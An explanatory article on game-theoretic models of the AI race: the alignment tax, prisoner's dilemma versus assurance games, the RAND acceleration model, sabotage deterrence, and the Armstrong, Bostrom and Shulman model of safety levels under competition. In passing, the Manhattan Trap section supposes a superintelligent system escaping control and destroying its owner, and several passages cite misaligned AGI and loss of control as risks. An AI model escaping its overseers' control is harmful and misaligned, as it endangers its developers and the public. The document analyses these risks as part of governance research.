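# Can rival AI developers agree to pay for safety? Game-theoretic models of the AI race

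## What is the safety cost, and when is an agreement to pay it stable?

Game-theoretic models of the AI race describe mathematically how rival developers, which may be companies or states, build advanced AI at the same time and each decide how much to spend on making it safe. A developer that tests its system for longer, or holds back features it does not yet understand, gives up an advantage that a careless rival keeps. If being first matters enough, each developer may skip these precautions for fear that the other will, even if both would prefer that neither did. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have modelled this situation since 2013 to learn when rivals could agree to take precautions and then keep to the agreement.

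Before the mathematics was applied to AI, economists had used it to model patent races, in which several firms pay for research and the first to finish collects the reward, and students of war had used it to model arms races. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, traces the arms-race work back through Thomas Schelling (1960), Glenn Snyder (1971) and Robert Jervis (1978), who wrote on the "security dilemma", in which a state arms for its own protection, alarms its neighbours, and so sets off the build-up it feared.

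### What a developer gives up

The safety cost is the money, speed or performance a developer gives up by taking precautions that a careless rival skips. Part of it is staff and computing power, because researchers study how a system fails instead of improving it, and chips run tests instead of training the next model. The rest is delay and a weaker product. *AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe's research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists limits on the finished system's speed, generality or capability among the things that may make it safer, along with money, talent and time for evaluation.

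Opinions about the size of the cost vary widely. According to Dafoe, optimists expect reliable safety to cost 1 to 10 percent as much as developing the system, a middle group expects 10 to 100 percent, and pessimists expect more than 100 percent, because they think a safe superintelligence is like a moon rocket that has to work without a test launch. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum that many AI safety researchers use, describes the two extremes. Under "No Tax", a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one. Under "Max Tax", making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness.

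"Alignment tax" and "safety tax" are both names for this cost. Aligning an AI system means making it pursue what people intend. The earliest use quoted in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* is from a talk that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to another AI researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reading list in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* includes Yudkowsky's February 2017 essay on the extra development time that alignment takes. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits "safety tax" to the same talk and defines it as the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, since nobody collects it and much of the cost is not money. Engineers also often use the term more narrowly, for the ability a model loses on other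 tasks when they train it to behave.

Yudkowsky's Alignment Forum essay *Aligning adds time* is only about delay. It compares two projects with the same ideas and similar hardware. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than one-in-four chance of success. Yudkowsky proposes that the careful project will need at least 50 percent more time or two more years, whichever is less. A project that would take two years if done recklessly would take at least three if done carefully, and a six-year project would take at least eight. The extra time comes from longer test phases, building monitoring tools, slower approvals, human checks on each major step the system takes, and having to turn down quick solutions. The estimate is a judgement based on analogies with space probes, hospital equipment, secure operating systems and other cases,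 not a measurement.

In a race, delay hurts more than expense. Dafoe, in the Future of Humanity Institute agenda, defines a technology race by the large gains from being ahead of rivals. A developer can cover an extra expense by borrowing or out of its winnings, but a delay makes it less likely to win. Suppose that reaching the decisive AI system first rather than second is worth an extra 100, and that being cautious while its rival is careless cuts a developer's chance of arriving first from 50 to 30 percent. The delay then reduces its expected winnings by 20, before counting any spending on safety research. The delay may also come at an awkward time. On one view that Dafoe describes, the safety problem would be manageable if researchers had two years to work on it once the system existed, and close to hopeless if they did not. The delay would then come at the very end of the race.

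The distinction between money and speed is not sharp, though. In Jensen and colleagues' model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance, so whatever it uses for one is unavailable for the other. They also point out that the cost can fall to zero where customers insist on safety, because few people would buy a self-driving car that was prone to crashing, even if it performed well otherwise.

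### Three games in one table

A game, in the mathematical sense, has players, a set of choices for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each combination of choices. The simplest version of the AI race has two developers. Each either pays the safety cost or skips it, without seeing what the other does. (Game theorists would say that a developer "cooperates" or "defects".) Four standard letters cover everything that can happen to a developer:

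| | Rival pays | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | R | S |
| Developer skips | T | P |

R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T is the temptation to defect, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the sucker's payoff, which a developer gets when only it takes precautions. The rival faces the same table with the roles exchanged.

A best response is the choice that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Comparing the two letters in a column shows which choice that is. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is making a best response, so no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

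Let T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. If the rival pays, skipping earns 8 and paying earns 6. If the rival skips, skipping earns 2 and paying earns 0. Each developer does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and earn 2, although both would have earned 6 by paying. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at RAND in 1950, as Abraham and colleagues recount, and Albert Tucker named it. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept silent.

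A developer might value a solo lead less because it has come to fear what a hurried system could do. If this lowers T from 8 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a developer whose rival pays earns 6 by paying and only 5 by skipping, so mutual payment is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual skipping is still an equilibrium too, since a developer that switched to paying alone would drop from 2 to 0, but both developers prefer mutual payment. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. Neither developer wants to exploit the other, so the only obstacle to mutual payment is that each is unsure whether the other will pay.

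In the third game, T is back at 8 and R falls from 6 to 1. Skipping is again the better choice in both columns, but now the developers are also better off when both skip, getting 2 each instead of the 1 each they would get if both paid. Game theorists call this a deadlock. It arises when precautions cost the developers more than they are worth to them. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) describes something close to a deadlock in a model where more profitable strategies spread through a population of competing developers. For some combinations of development speed and disaster risk, developers skip precautions and are better off as a group for doing so, and a penalty on skipping only suppresses useful innovation.

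Two developers skimp on safety in both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock, so the games look alike to an outsider. The difference is that developers would welcome an enforceable treaty in a prisoner's dilemma but would not want one in a deadlock. Which game the AI race most resembles depends mainly on how large the prize is relative to the danger.

Players in an assurance game can reach either of its two equilibria, and the better one is not always more likely. Take T = 5, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0 again, and suppose a developer has no idea what its rival will do, so it treats paying and skipping as equally likely. Paying earns 6 or 0, an average of 3, while skipping earns 5 or 2, an average of 3.5. The developer skips, even though it would do better if both paid. In a symmetric two-choice game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice has the higher average payoff when the rival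 is equally likely to do either. Here that is mutual skipping. If T falls further, to 3, the average for skipping drops to 2.5 and mutual payment becomes risk-dominant. In general, mutual payment is risk-dominant when R + S > T + P.

The same arithmetic gives the confidence that a developer needs before it pays. If it believes that its rival will pay with probability q, then paying is worth qR + (1 − q)S and skipping is worth qT + (1 − q)P. In an assurance game, paying is better when

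q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The games with T = 5 and T = 3 are both assurance games with the same preferred outcome, but the first requires more trust. The developer must be more than two-thirds sure that its rival will keep the agreement when T = 5, but only more than 40 percent sure when T = 3.

### What makes an agreement hold

Suppose the two developers agree to pay the safety cost. Courts can hold companies to some contracts, but great powers, as the Future of Humanity Institute agenda notes, have no powerful legal structure within which to bind themselves. Outsiders also can't easily see how much care a laboratory is taking. It therefore makes sense to ask whether either developer would gain by secretly breaking the agreement. If neither would, the agreement is self-enforcing, which is what "stable" means in these models. The breach must be secret so that the rival's behaviour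 stays the same, as the definition of a Nash equilibrium requires. In the two-by-two game, then, an agreement to pay is self-enforcing if mutual payment is a Nash equilibrium, and otherwise it needs outside support.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a developer that cheats secretly gets 8 while an honest signatory gets 6, so signing alone does not remove the incentive to cheat. In the assurance game with T = 5, the cheat gets 5, which is 1 less than it would get by complying. An agreement can help there without any penalty, because it gives each developer a reason to expect the better of the two equilibria. But it is still fragile, because a signatory does best to skip safety if it thinks the chance that the other will comply is below two-thirds. Abraham and colleagues find a similar weakness in all the games they analyse, because a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to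 accelerate too. They conclude that ways of verifying a rival's conduct can help even countries that both want to cooperate.

All of this assumes a one-shot game, in which each developer chooses once. In a repeated game, developers choose again in every round and can react to earlier choices. If they are patient enough and can detect a breach, the fear of retaliation may deter breaches that would benefit a developer in a single round. Real developers revise their plans all the time, which favours the repeated version. But Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thought on most or all economic and military tasks) as a one-time event that ends the game.

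The payoffs also depend on whom an accident hurts. A private risk harms only the developer who took it, as when a faulty product leads to a recall or a ruinous lawsuit, so that developer has a selfish reason to weigh the risk in full. When one developer's system endangers every developer, the risk is shared, and the developer responsible has a selfish reason to count only its own part of the damage. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models shared risk, with two states racing to deploy a technology that endangers them both.

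The value of caution against a careless rival depends on how a model represents shared risk. In the basic model of Abraham and colleagues, both countries bear the same fixed cost if either one accelerates, and the cost is no higher if both do. A country that is certain its rival will accelerate therefore prevents no harm by holding back, and only lowers its own chance of coming first. Jensen and colleagues, in their main version, instead give each developer an independent chance of causing a disaster. If two developers each have a 10 percent chance, both avoid disaster with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If one of them removes its own risk entirely, the figure rises to 90 percent, so caution keeps some value even against a reckless rival. They also try a variant in which only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. A developer's precautions then protect people only if it wins,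 and they use computing power that it could otherwise use to win.

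## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer prefers racing while its rival holds back (T) to both holding back (R), and in an assurance game this preference is reversed. Abraham and colleagues express this comparison as a formula. They model two countries, such as the United States and China, and build every payoff from four quantities, so that readers can see what conditions would produce each game.

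### The line between the two games

Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. It either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one of them gets there first. The payoffs depend on:

- A, the value of developing AGI first;
- B, the value of coming second and adopting what the other country built;
- x, the chance that a country holding back still comes first against a rival that accelerates, which is below one half;
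- c, the harm that each country suffers if either accelerates, through loss of control, misuse or conflict between great powers.

The prize is therefore A − B. Two countries that make the same choice have an even chance of winning it, so one country's expected payoffs are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

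Suppose the rival holds back. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The prize is worth A − B, so the gain is

k = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

Accelerating also brings on a harm of c that nobody would otherwise have suffered, so it pays only if k is greater than c.

If the rival accelerates, a country that does the same raises its chance from x to 0.5, which is again worth k. Both countries suffer c whether or not it does, so accelerating is always the best response to acceleration. Both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration, by c. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma if k exceeds c, and an assurance game if c exceeds k. It can't be a deadlock as long as c is positive.

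For example, let A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3. Then k = 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and the payoffs for two different values of c are:

| | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates alone (T) | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Both hold back (R) | 7 | 7 |
| Both accelerate (P) | 6 | 5 |
| Holds back alone (S) | 4.8 | 3.8 |

With c = 1, a country does better by accelerating alone (7.2) than when both countries hold back (7), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 2, accelerating alone yields only 6.2, which makes it an assurance game. If c is read as the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size, countries may move from one game to the other just by changing their minds about how likely a catastrophe is.

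The formula also limits how much harm the countries can expect in a prisoner's dilemma. Since x can't fall below zero, k can't exceed half the prize, which is 3 in the example. If the expected harm is more than half the prize, the game is an assurance game, however much speed a country gains by being careless.

### How much trust restraint requires

In the assurance game, a country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Accelerating gains a country k whatever the rival does, and it causes additional harm only if the rival would have held back, so the expected additional harm is qc. Holding back is better when qc is greater than k, or

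q > k/c.

With c = 2 the threshold is 1.2/2, so a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will. The threshold falls to 40 percent with c = 3 and to 10 percent with c = 12. With c = 1 it is 120 percent, so no amount of confidence would be enough.

Restraint is risk-dominant when the threshold is below 50 percent, which requires c to exceed 2k, or a harm above 2.4 in the example. If the harm is between 1.2 and 2.4, neither country would want to break an agreement it trusted, but a country with no idea what its rival will do should accelerate. Inspections could help in that range. They can't sustain an agreement by themselves when c is below k, because a country would then want to accelerate even with proof that its rival had stopped.

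### The case that racing is forced

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out and criticises the case for racing. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that it will give whoever controls it a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate everyone else), that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. Some add reasons to go fast that have little to do with rivals. AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes sooner, and safety researchers may learn more from studying more capable systems. The paper represents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone.

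Much of the public argument for racing is about the payoff from holding back alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but it doesn't settle which game this is, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in both. Someone who thinks the race is a prisoner's dilemma has to argue that the United States would gain by racing even if it were certain that China had stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that there would be no urgent need to race without the belief that rivals are racing. This counts against a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that would lose its reason to race if its rival stopped is in an assurance game.

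*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the more radical argument that countries race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is", because a misaligned AGI would harm the winner and the loser alike, so the harm cancels out when a country compares winning with losing. The same cancellation occurs in the right-hand column of the RAND table, where the rival accelerates and c drops out, but not in the left-hand column. So the argument works for a country that is sure someone will build the dangerous system anyway. The size of the catastrophe does matter to a country that sees even a 10 percent chance of restraint, since that country should hold back if c is more than ten times k.

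Nuclear weapons are the usual precedent for the AI race, and *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, gives a simple model of the nuclear arms race. Building a bomb costs 1, and a country that builds first can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder therefore gains 1 and its rival loses 2, but if both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but it leaves out any danger to a country from its own bomb. The main argument for treating the AI race as an assurance game, or trust dilemma, is that AI would be dangerous to its builder too.

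### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument, as their opponents do, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. They argue that winning would then be dangerous in three ways. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to overpower a great power's military could destroy its owner if it escaped control. The few people in charge of the system could overturn the winner's own democracy. A state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

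In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. By the general formula for an assurance game, a state with these payoffs should hold back if it believes there is more than a one-in-nine chance, or about 11 percent, that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman argue that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, so verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

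That follows if the danger grows while the prize stays the same. But a decisive military advantage would make the prize bigger as well. If k and c both double, k/c stays the same, and so does the trust needed for restraint. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore requires the danger to grow faster than the prize. In another of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States doesn't, an outcome it considers just as bad. It goes ahead because the first risk is smaller. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

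Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game by changing one payoff at a time:

| | Racing view | Mutual racing is more dangerous | Winning may not bring dominance | Cooperation brings benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races alone (T) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race (P) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds back alone (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
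| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Borderline | Assurance game |

Which game the countries are playing depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact sizes. Making mutual racing worse doesn't turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because each country would still prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. The two sides disagree about whether the payoff from racing alone (T) is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), which in the RAND model is the comparison between k and c.

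The last change in the table is the easiest to question. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks, but two countries that held back without working together on safety might not get all of that benefit. The change may also have been unnecessary. They subtract the dangers of racing only when both countries race, although one country racing alone could just as easily lead to misaligned AGI or a preventive war. If they had also subtracted 1 for these dangers from the lone racer's payoff, it would have fallen to 2 after the deduction for doubts about dominance. That is below the 3 for mutual restraint, so the game would already have been an assurance game.

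They are less sure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and take no position on it, but they argue that rivals are rarely certain to race. In 2025, they pointed out that governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. A country that begins to race may persuade its rival to do the same. In terms of the RAND model, racing lowers each side's estimate of q, and the prediction that the other side will race can be self-fulfilling.

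Young (2025) writes in *Who's Driving?* that without intervention AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma, and the paper is mostly about how to escape from one. Even so, Young is often grouped with those who consider the race a trust dilemma, for instance by Roussel and colleagues. In the model, developers choose repeatedly, share knowledge that becomes more valuable as more of them contribute, and face audits and punishment if they defect. Cooperation can then be an equilibrium. But the proof is only a sketch, and it relies on a theorem that assumes perfect monitoring, whereas Young's audits miss a fifth of the breaches they look for. At most, the paper supports the claim that institutions could make cooperation stable. It doesn't show that cooperation is stable in a single round without them.

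### Changing the assumptions

The RAND model has one winner, and the prize is the difference in value between winning and coming second. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would bring dominance. A country might need to be many steps ahead, and its rivals could catch up by stealing its models, training their own systems on its models' outputs, or sabotaging its data centres. If coming second were worth 7 instead of 4, the prize would fall from 6 to 3, k would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the prisoner's dilemma with c = 1 would become an assurance game that requires 60 percent confidence. The prize and k could instead rise if AI systems speed up AI research so much that a small lead quickly becomes a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control, which would raise c along with k.

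Coming second could even be better than coming first, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge among the limitations of their model. A follower may be able to copy the leader's discoveries cheaply and learn from its accidents. If B is greater than A, k is negative and a country does best by holding back, whatever its rival does. But in the model someone always develops AGI, so it can't describe two countries that each wait for the other to go first.

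The model probably also oversimplifies the shared cost. Both countries suffer c if either accelerates, even when the careful one wins. This makes sense if the race itself causes the harm, for example by starting a war. It makes less sense if the harm comes from a carelessly built AGI, since a careless country that loses never finishes one. If only a careless winner causes harm, a country that accelerates alone causes c with probability 1 − x, and the dividing line rises from k to k/(1 − x), or about 1.7 in the example. With c = 2, the confidence needed for restraint rises from 60 to 75 percent. But if c is above k/x, which is 4 here, a country should hold back even against a rival that accelerates, because it then has a 30 percent chance of winning and preventing the harm.

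The assumption that matters most is that a second accelerating country adds no further danger. Suppose instead that it adds a harm d, which both countries suffer on top of c. Holding back is then the best response to acceleration whenever d is greater than k, and four games are possible:

| | d less than k | d greater than k |
|---|---|---|
| c less than k | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| c greater than k | Assurance game | Both hold back |

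In chicken, each country wants to do the opposite of what its rival does, so one races and the other holds back. Abraham and colleagues consider this game unrealistic for AGI, but it arises in the example if c = 1 and d = 1.5. Accelerating alone (7.2) then beats mutual restraint (7), and holding back alone (4.8) beats mutual acceleration (4.5). In the bottom right-hand cell, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in their model under which both countries pause out of self-interest, an outcome they call "Safe Harmony".

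The size of d depends on whether the two countries' systems would fail for the same reasons. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, as in the earlier example, the first racer adds 10 percentage points of risk and the second adds 9, so d is 90 percent of c. With k = 1.2, the race is then an assurance game only if c is between 1.2 and about 1.33. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it both countries hold back without needing to trust each other. The range is wide only if a second racer adds much less danger than the first, perhaps because both use similar methods and would make the same mistakes. Neither side of the dispute has measured how much danger a second racer adds.

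### Sabotage as a further option

The RAND model gives countries two choices, but they can also interfere with each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, models the United States and China in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where sabotage is possible. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes competition more intense and less stable. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition helps players cooperate in many games.

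Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of sabotage would have the opposite effect. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that tried to dominate through AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. The threat lowers T, the payoff from accelerating alone. In the RAND example with c = 1, T is only 0.2 higher than the payoff from mutual restraint, so an expected loss from sabotage of just over 0.2 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

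The threat works only if the racing country believes it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that it is not credible because neither country has the means to carry it out short of nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that sabotage could slow a rival temporarily but doubt that it could stop progress permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country do without the large data centres that are easiest to attack. In Root's model, the conditions for cooperation could instead appear once Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time, including misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

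## How much safety do rivals choose when safety is a matter of degree?

In the models so far, each developer either takes precautions or skips them. A real developer can also test a system for three months instead of six, so a race may reduce precautions without eliminating them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a matter of degree. It first appeared as a Future of Humanity Institute technical report, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Roussel and colleagues call it the first formal model of a race to the bottom on the way to superintelligence, and several later models build on it.

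### The score and the payoffs

Each of n developers, which the paper calls teams, has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, builds the decisive system. That system works as intended with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

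For example, a developer with capability 1.5 and safety 0.8 scores 0.7 and loses to a rival with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The less capable developer wins because it is less careful, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent instead of 20 percent.

A developer gets 1 if it wins and avoids disaster, and 1 − e if a rival does. A disaster gives everyone 0. The number e, which runs from 0 to 1, is the developers' enmity. With e = 0 they don't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The prize for coming first is e, the difference between a developer's payoff when it wins safely and when a rival does.

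Precautions have some benefit for the developer that takes them. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that otherwise nobody would take any, with or without competition. A winner that took no precautions would take over a world worth nothing. So each developer weighs the better chance of winning that comes with fewer precautions against the lower value of the win.

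### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, developers don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because AI researchers knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

All the developers are then in the same position, so there should be a single safety level s that they all choose and none wants to change. Each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

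- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The more widely capabilities are spread, the less likely a small step is to carry it past the leader.
- Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain is εes/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

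At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1. With e = 1 and µ = 2, two developers choose s = 1 and there is no risk of disaster. Five developers choose s = 0.4, and the risk is 60 percent.

All five developers would prefer an agreement on complete safety, because it would raise each one's expected payoff from 0.08 (0.2 × 0.4) to 0.2, a one-in-five chance of a safe win. But the agreement is not self-enforcing. If four developers keep to it, the fifth does best by secretly lowering its safety to 0.7, which raises its chance of winning from 20 to 35 percent and its expected payoff to 0.245. Below 0.7, the added risk would outweigh the gain in speed. An agreement on complete safety is self-enforcing only if µ is at least en, as it is for the two developers.

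### When each developer knows its own capability

If each developer knows its own capability x but not its rivals', safety should rise with capability, because stronger developers can be more careful without falling behind. One candidate rule is s = kx, where k is a constant still to be found. Under this rule the most capable developer always has the highest score, so a developer wins with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all its rivals are weaker.

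If a developer lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. Armstrong and colleagues again set the value of these extra wins equal to the added risk in the races the developer would have won anyway. The result is k = 1/(1 + e(n − 1)), so

s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)),

up to a maximum of 1. When e = 1 this is just x/n.

The risk of disaster depends on how capable the winner is. The best of n developers has an average capability of nµ/(n + 1), which is 4/3 for two developers when µ = 2. Its average safety is half of that, or 2/3, and the risk is 33 percent. The best of five has an average capability of 5/3, but it divides this by five, so its average safety is only 1/3 and the risk is 67 percent. In general, the risk is

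1 − nµ/((n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1)))

as long as µ is no greater than 1 + e(n − 1). Above that, the strongest developers reach complete safety and the risk becomes (1 + e(n − 1))ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ).

Two developers that would have been completely safe without knowing their capabilities now run a one-in-three risk, because a developer that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks. Suppose they had agreed on complete safety before learning their capabilities, when the agreement was self-enforcing, and one then finds that its own capability is only 0.5. If it keeps the agreement, it has a 25 percent chance of winning. Lowering its safety to 0.75 raises that chance to 37.5 percent and its expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.28, so the agreement is no longer self-enforcing.

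### When everyone's capability is public

In the third case all capabilities are common knowledge, and safety depends on the capability gap Δ between the best developer and the second best. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so a win is worth at most s − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower is content to lose if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that the leader can be as safe as

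s = Δ/e

without being overtaken, again up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead can afford a safety level of only 0.3.

The gap between the top two developers averages µ/(n + 1). When µ = 2, that is 2/3 for two developers and 1/3 for five. If µ is no greater than e, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). If µ is greater than e, the leader may have a longer lead than it needs for complete safety. The extra lead doesn't reduce the risk any further, so the risk is higher than this formula gives by (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ). With e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 42 percent for two developers and 67 percent for five.

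The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2 at this and two lower levels of enmity:

| Enmity | Developers | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| e = 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| e = 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| e = 0.1 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information raises the danger, and called it an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that does harm when people have it. The risk is never higher when developers know no one's capabilities, including their own, than in the other two cases. Whether it is worse for developers to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the model's parameters. With private information, a disaster requires a weak winner, so every developer must be weak. With public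 information, it requires only that the top two developers are close in capability, which remains fairly likely even when capabilities vary a lot. If µ = 10 and e = 1, two developers run a risk of about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public. Public information can be safer when enmity is low, for example with two developers and e = 0.1.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revised the prediction in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a weaker developer sometimes wins by luck, and public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead almost guarantees a win.

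### What µ and enmity stand for

Armstrong and colleagues describe µ as the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes it as the difficulty of building the system compared with the difficulty of making it safe. Both descriptions can mislead, because adding the same amount to every developer's capability would change nothing, since only differences in score matter. µ measures how far apart the developers' capabilities are likely to be, compared with the advantage a developer could gain by dropping all precautions, which is always 1. If complete safety slowed developers half as much, the effect would be the same as doubling µ. As µ approaches zero, the developers become equally capable, so precautions alone decide who wins, and in equilibrium no developer takes any.

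In all three cases, a higher µ lowers the risk unless it is already zero. But µ depends mostly on the technology, and the paper's only suggestion for raising it is to steer research towards approaches in which a developer gains little by taking risks.

Because a safe win is worth 1 and a disaster 0, enmity (e) is what a developer loses when a rival wins safely, divided by what it loses in a disaster. If it would lose 10 when a rival wins safely and 100 in a disaster, then e = 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that enmity rises with existing rivalry and with the size of the advantage at stake. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany, and even bitter rivals are unlikely to take great risks over a slightly better fighter jet.

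The ratio also falls when a disaster looks worse. The 2013 model already allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing when e is below 1, although Roussel and colleagues present this as a difference between that model and theirs. In their model, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. These payoffs correspond to an enmity of W/(1 + C) on Armstrong and colleagues' scale. A state that stands to lose everything by coming second (W = 1), but values a catastrophe at −9, has an enmity of 0.1.

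Lower enmity always helps because a developer gains less by overtaking a rival, while the risk the developer adds by doing so stays the same. In the table, the risk with five developers and no information falls from 60 percent to zero as enmity (e) falls from 1 to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that nations and groups could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects. Bova and colleagues show that a pledge to give away part of the winner's profits can have the same effect, because it narrows the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs.

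With private information, though, some risk remains however low enmity gets. For two developers and µ = 2, the risk approaches 8 percent as enmity (e) approaches zero. A weak developer can expect to beat only weaker rivals, which would be even less careful. It therefore has a reason to want to win even if it has no enmity toward them.

### When an extra developer lowers the risk

More developers usually mean more danger. Without information, each developer in a larger field has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by adding risk. With public information, adding developers narrows the gap between the top two.

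Private information can reverse this. With e = 0.1 and µ = 2, the risk of disaster is 10 percent for two developers, 5 percent for three and 3 percent for five. Each developer becomes less careful as the field grows, choosing complete safety only once its capability reaches 1.1 with one rival or 1.4 with four. But a disaster can happen only if every developer is below the threshold, and the chance of that falls from 30 percent with two developers to 17 percent with five. In those races, the winner is also likely to be closer to the threshold when it is the best of five, which lowers the average risk from one-third to one-sixth.

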